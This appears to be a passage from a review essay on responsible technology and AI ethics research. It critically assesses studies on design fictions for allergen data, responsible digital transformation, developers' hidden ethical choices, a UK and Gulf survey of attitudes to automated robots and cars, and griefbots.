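|---|---|---|
| Minutes of a governance meeting | The data trust's council reviewing a proposed app | Who is responsible for approving new uses of the data |
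| ALLERT, a mobile app | Screens for scanning food and recording sensitivity to 14 allergens | Privacy and the use of health data |
| A three-minute documentary | People in the food industry describing a false allergen alert | How a data error affects different businesses |
| Smart packaging | A small screen on the food, updated over the internet | Data quality, ethical production and sustainability |

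In the last stage, outsiders assessed the objects in an online workshop. The University of Nottingham's *The ethics of digital technology in the food sector* describes them as experts in food and technology. They used the Moral-IT deck, a set of cards that each name an ethical or legal consideration, and picked the cards that represented a benefit or a harm.

They saw physical safety and consumer protection as benefits, and bias, liability and the handling of sensitive data as harms. Some cards went into both groups. More open data might help small producers to challenge powerful companies, but it might also strengthen the companies already best placed to use it. Trust could also be both a benefit and a harm, since people who trusted the system blindly might stop taking sensible precautions. The documentary raised a worry about fairness, because a business could suffer from being associated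 with an error that was not its fault.

The smart packaging was the best example of the method at work. Its designers wanted to give people up-to-date warnings, but as soon as participants saw it, they objected to the electricity it would need and the waste from putting a screen on every packet. An abstract discussion of sustainability might well have missed these objections.

The project did not change any working system. Participants suggested that designers could use the criticisms to make a better version, but Craigon and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and describe the project as laying a foundation for "potential action". In terms of the AREA framework, they anticipated, reflected and engaged quite thoroughly, but had little opportunity to act.

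They also claim that the objects raised issues that nobody would have considered otherwise. That may be true, but they had no comparison group. A simple test would be to give one group the objects and another a two-page description of the same system, then compare the problems each group found. The outsiders in the workshop evaluated the imaginary system, not the method. Craigon had also helped create the card deck.

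The lessons are even harder to apply to machine learning. The objects showed the system's consequences but not how AI contributed to them. Craigon and colleagues consider this realistic, since users rarely see the AI in the products they use, but they concede that the issues raised may be hard to turn into specific steps in developing AI. A false allergen alert could come from a badly trained model or a supplier's typing error, and these need different remedies. The approach is probably most useful when a team is still deciding whether to build something and for whom.

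### Responsible digital transformation

A company that buys an allergen tracker faces a wider problem than the tracker's designers do, because the technology may change how the whole business works. Zimmer and colleagues discuss such changes in their 2023 editorial, *Responsibility of/in digital transformation*. They observe that researchers have mostly judged digital transformation by its economic results, such as higher revenue or new customers, a focus that reflects a company's responsibility to its shareholders. They want organisations to answer to employees, society and the environment too.

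Their framework has two parts. Responsibility *of* digital transformation concerns its outcomes, and responsibility *in* digital transformation concerns the process. An organisation could use it roughly as follows:

1. Adopt a shared set of values as a reference point. Zimmer and colleagues choose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the United Nations' sustainable development goals.
2. Turn those values into criteria for judging outcomes.
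3. Choose the technology that conflicts least with the values, and be open about the trade-offs.
4. Evaluate the outcomes regularly with stakeholders, and agree on countermeasures if they fall short.

The fourth step is there because outcomes keep changing as people adapt a system to new uses.

Zimmer and colleagues give two reasons for relying on existing declarations. A company cannot survey everyone its technology might affect, including its future employees. The declarations also come from bodies with democratic or legal legitimacy, so a company cannot invent values that suit it. The first reason is persuasive. The second is weaker, because governments adopted both declarations and not all of those governments were democratic. Relying on the declarations still compares well with letting each company write its own principles.

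The editorial does not apply the framework to a case, but the smart packaging can serve as one. Suppose a supermarket chain is considering the packaging. The development goals include good health, which favours the screens, and responsible consumption, which counts against them. The chain could count allergic reactions among its customers and weigh the electronic waste. It might then notice a less wasteful option, such as a printed code that customers scan with their phones, although this would not help those without smartphones.

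The framework would get the company to consider effects that a sales forecast leaves out, and to record why it chose one option over another. It would not determine how much waste is acceptable to prevent one allergic reaction. As with AI ethics guidelines, agreeing on the values does not settle how to apply them. Zimmer and colleagues recognise this, and their 14 questions for future research include how to identify the relevant stakeholders and how to derive criteria from the reference points. The supermarket would need at least provisional answers to both before it could use the framework.

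## Studies of developers, organisations, the public and the research literature

Design fictions and causal models are of little use to developers who don't notice that they face an ethical decision. Researchers have to study developers to find out how often they miss such decisions and what stops them from acting on the ones they do notice. The journal has published a little research of this kind, along with a survey of public attitudes and several literature reviews, but it seems to have published few studies of particular organisations.

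### Ethical choices that look technical

Shanley edited the Coded Ethics special issue with Tricia Griffin, a colleague at Maastricht. Their premise was that AI developers often treat decisions with serious ethical consequences as purely technical. The call on AoIR's mailing list uses the term "veiled ethical agency" for this. Users of the finished system cannot see these decisions, and developers sometimes miss them too because they are focused on making the system work. The guest editors preferred mixed teams of authors, such as a data scientist and a sociologist.

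In *AI's moral architects*, a Maastricht University interview about her doctoral thesis, Griffin gives the example of the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to be fraudsters. She points out that somebody programmed the algorithm and set its parameters. That person may have thought they were only choosing variables that seemed to improve the predictions. She adds that the public discussion of the scandal never included the developers.

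The premise is plausible, but a call for papers is not evidence for it, and it is unclear which articles, if any, resulted from this one. In a later listing, *Coded Ethics*, the *Journal of Responsible Technology* moved the deadline to 31 October 2024 and the decision date to 1 April 2025.

The premise is also hard to test. The guest editors asked for first-hand accounts from people in the field, but a developer who mistook an ethical decision for a technical one is unlikely to mention it when asked about ethics. A researcher could instead ask developers to explain every major choice in a project, or sit in on their meetings, and then work out which choices had ethical consequences.

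### Deepfakes and the norms of software engineering

*Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering* (Robinson, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is the journal's closest thing to a case study of AI development. It examines the work of an open-source community on deepfakes, synthetic media that can convincingly show real people doing things they never did. People in open-source communities share code and improve it together, often without a common employer. The article appeared in June 2024, before submissions for Coded Ethics opened, but it addresses much the same problem.

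Robinson and colleagues argue that software engineers usually think of responsibility as liability, so when something goes wrong the main question is whom to blame. This makes people defensive, and they learn less from errors than people in aviation or clinical medicine do. Engineers also tend to regard their work as ethically neutral and to leave wider questions to their managers. Trainees whom Robinson and colleagues have taught say things like "I have to do what I get paid to do" when asked about unsavoury assignments.

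An older case they retell shows how this can hurt someone. An engineer had to write a program that moved an X-ray device to various positions above a table. The program worked, but a technician later set the device to "table-top height" while a patient was on the table, and it crushed the patient. The requirements included no safeguard, and the engineer had solved only the problem as given. This is close to what Shanley and Griffin mean by a veiled decision, because leaving out a safety check looked like following the specification.

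Robinson and colleagues combine two existing theories to replace the liability model. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who contributes to an unjust social process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they broke no rule. Her best-known example was the link between people who buy clothes and the sweatshop workers who make them. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star, with Karen Ruhleder, argued that infrastructure is a relationship between people and things. The internet, for instance, does not support communication for a blind person who has no voice or braille system. Robinson and colleagues use the term "infrastructural injustice" for harm that arises through the shared tools, habits and norms of software work.

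Young's theory distinguishes people's responsibilities by their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. One could apply these four criteria to face-swapping software. The maintainers of the code have power over its default settings, and some gain privilege in the form of a professional reputation. People whose faces appear in fake pornography have the strongest interest in change, but little power to bring it about. A site that hosts the code already has staff and rules, so it can organise a collective response.

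This suits a community that has no employer to sue. Contributors can still blame each other, as in the founding editors' network of responsibilities, but Young's four considerations at least give them specific points to debate. The article offers limited evidence about engineers. Robinson and colleagues chose the deepfake case to illustrate a theory, and much of their support for the norms comes from their own teaching and from work published between 1995 and 2001, so the article does not establish how common these attitudes are now.

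### What developers report

Interviews published outside the journal give a more favourable picture of developers. Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for her thesis and found that they compartmentalise their work, but also realise they have ethical agency and face dilemmas about it. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a paper she co-wrote, also concludes that AI developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role at work.

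That seems to contradict the norm of ethical neutrality, but both accounts could be right. Attitudes may have changed since the 1990s. Developers who agree to a long conversation about ethics are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues. And a developer can privately feel responsible for a product but act at work as if only the manager were responsible, which is roughly what one would expect if the norm were strong.

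The developers' accounts of the obstacles they faced are more informative than their views of themselves. One developer had to balance fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding its implications. Many told Griffin that they lacked the tools, or a community of colleagues, to make such decisions well. Conference audiences examine a new model's technical merits but seldom its ethics. A developer who objects to a request can quit, deliberately do the job badly, falsely claim that it isn't feasible, or become a whistleblower and probably lose their career.

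A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 AI ethics practitioners, including company employees, academics and consultants, to describe obstacles higher up in the organisation. Technology companies often release products despite ethical concerns to attract investment and stay ahead of competitors. Some also keep their responsible AI teams separate from the teams that do the core work. Relatively few companies that published AI principles changed their operations much as a result.

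The developers and the ethics practitioners therefore agree that the problem lies largely in the workplace, which makes the conclusion more credible than either study alone would. However, developers may prefer to blame their employers, and ethics staff may overestimate how much would improve if people listened to them.

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers, quality assurance staff and security experts. Their familiarity with ethics principles, government initiatives and ways of reducing risk varied by role and region, which is a good reason not to generalise from 40 developers or 25 ethics practitioners to everyone who works on AI. But even in a larger sample, people describe their own conduct and may exaggerate how carefully they behave. Code and internal documents, such as those Cech examined for EnerCoach and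 AMAS, are better evidence of what an organisation did. A convincing study of veiled decisions would need both these records and staff members' own accounts, which are better evidence of what they noticed and decided not to raise.

Griffin thinks universities share the blame because they tend to add ethics courses to degrees as an afterthought and teach them too theoretically. The journal has recently published two literature reviews on such teaching. *A UK perspective on responsible education for responsible AI* (Klyshbekova, Reyes Cruz and colleagues, 2025) combines a multidisciplinary review with a framework for evaluating courses. *An exploratory thematic review of the emerging field of RRI education* (Griesdoorn, Kroesen and Vermaas, 2026) covers the teaching of responsible research and innovation.

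### A cleaning robot and a smart car

The journal's most detailed evidence on public attitudes comes from an online survey of 316 adults in the UK and 323 in the Arab states of the Gulf, run from late October to mid-December 2023. *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI* (Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's ethical concern depends on how much an AI system does by itself (automation) and how serious its errors could be (criticality).

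They described a cleaning robot, whose errors are manageable, and a smart car, whose errors could be serious, each in a version that needs human guidance and one that mostly does not. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, with the statement "I am concerned about potential risks associated with this AI technology" and with another that the application could bring positive changes for themselves and society. They then rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were about its ethical implications. The average answers were:

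| Scenario | Risk, UK / Gulf (1–6) | Positive change, UK / Gulf (1–6) | Ethical concern, UK / Gulf (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, low automation | 2.60 / 3.42 | 4.17 / 4.66 | 2.90 / 4.83 |
| Cleaning robot, high automation | 2.63 / 3.35 | 4.66 / 4.85 | 3.05 / 4.48 |
| Smart car, low automation | 4.44 / 4.06 | 3.68 / 4.47 | 5.18 / 5.54 |
| Smart car, high automation | 5.16 / 4.26 | 3.20 / 4.44 | 6.49 / 5.76 |

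British participants expected more benefit from the robot when it worked by itself but less from the car when it drove itself, so they did not object to automation in general. Their average ethical concern was more than twice as high for the most automated car as for the simplest robot, while Gulf participants' concern was only about a fifth higher. Rahman and colleagues describe the cultural differences as modest. That description fits how risk, benefit and concern relate to each other within each group, but it fits these averages less well.

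All the high-criticality scenarios involve a car, so the design cannot separate the effect of how serious the errors are from the effect of the product. Some of the difference may reflect how people feel about cars. Scenarios with a robot that handles dangerous chemicals and a car that only chooses the music would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. According to the article, each participant rated two of the four scenarios, but its statistical models for each scenario include nearly all participants, so most people evidently rated all four. Seeing all four together could have exaggerated the contrast.

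Within every scenario, people who saw more risk also expressed more ethical concern, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.67. This is unsurprising, since a person worried about a car's risks would probably count them among its ethical implications.

In the car scenarios, Rahman and colleagues' coefficients suggest that the link between risk and ethical concern was slightly stronger among people who expected more benefits from the car, since the term that combines risk and benefit is positive in both groups. The researchers report the opposite, that expecting benefits weakens the link. A better reading is that people who expect benefits are less concerned overall, but that the benefits reassure them less when they also see serious risks. The effect is small, as adding the term explains only one to four percentage points more of the variation in concern.

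The samples also do not represent either population. Participants came from a market research company's panel, were aged 18 to 60 and had to have some familiarity with AI. About 70% of the British group were women. The basic British result still fits the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023), a larger and more representative survey of over 4,000 adults from November 2022. In that survey, 72% were concerned about driverless cars. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for 10 of the 17 technologies covered, and the reverse was true for five.

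The survey by Rahman and colleagues also shows why a single score for "concern" can mislead. Nine in ten people thought AI for detecting cancer was broadly beneficial, yet 56% worried about relying on it too heavily and 47% about knowing who is responsible for its mistakes. The last worry is the problem of many hands from a patient's point of view. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of research on public attitudes, likewise finds that support varies widely with the task. It is therefore better to ask about particular uses, as Rahman and colleagues did, than about AI in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) finds that existing research does not adequately represent marginalised people, a gap that Rahman and colleagues' online panel does less to address.

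### Generative AI that imitates the dead

Some companies now use generative AI to make griefbots, or deadbots, which imitate a dead person's voice, memories and personality, usually from recordings and messages. In *Ethical and psychological implications of generative AI in digital afterlife technologies*, Mariyono (2025) reviewed 45 articles from 2020 to 2025 to find out what makes different cultures accept or reject them. The review sorts its material by theme and by strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.

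Mariyono concludes that acceptance depends heavily on whether the technology fits a community's rituals and has spiritual meaning for its members. The review reports high acceptance in Jewish and Japanese communities, but "ontological dissonance" among Hindu communities and the Luhya of western Kenya, presumably because the imitation conflicts with their beliefs about death and the person. The harms it identifies include products that exclude people by language or clash with mourning rituals, biased algorithms, and weak protection of privacy after death. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover the dead, although member states may make their own rules.

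Forty-five articles are probably too few to support the claims about whole communities. The articles also have to cover design, law and psychology, so the evidence on any one community may come from only a handful of them. Jewish communities also differ a great deal from one another, as do Hindu communities. A study of one congregation or town would justify a much narrower claim, even when it is included in a review.

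A systematic review can show which harms researchers have discussed and which groups they have neglected. Its reliability depends on the databases searched, the search terms and the reasons for excluding articles, because a different search might have found different communities. It can show how often deadbots harm bereaved people only if the underlying studies measured that. If most of the 45 articles are speculative, their agreement that a harm is possible is weak evidence of how common it is.

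Speculative scenarios can still reveal problems that a summary by culture would miss. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* uses three imagined scenarios, much as Craigon and colleagues used design fictions, and distinguishes between the person whose data a company uses, the person who holds the data after that person dies and the person who talks to the resulting deadbot. If a man agrees to the use of his messages, his daughter keeps them and his grandson talks to the deadbot, the man's consent does not show whether the conversations are good for the grandson. Researchers would have to follow children like him over time to find out.
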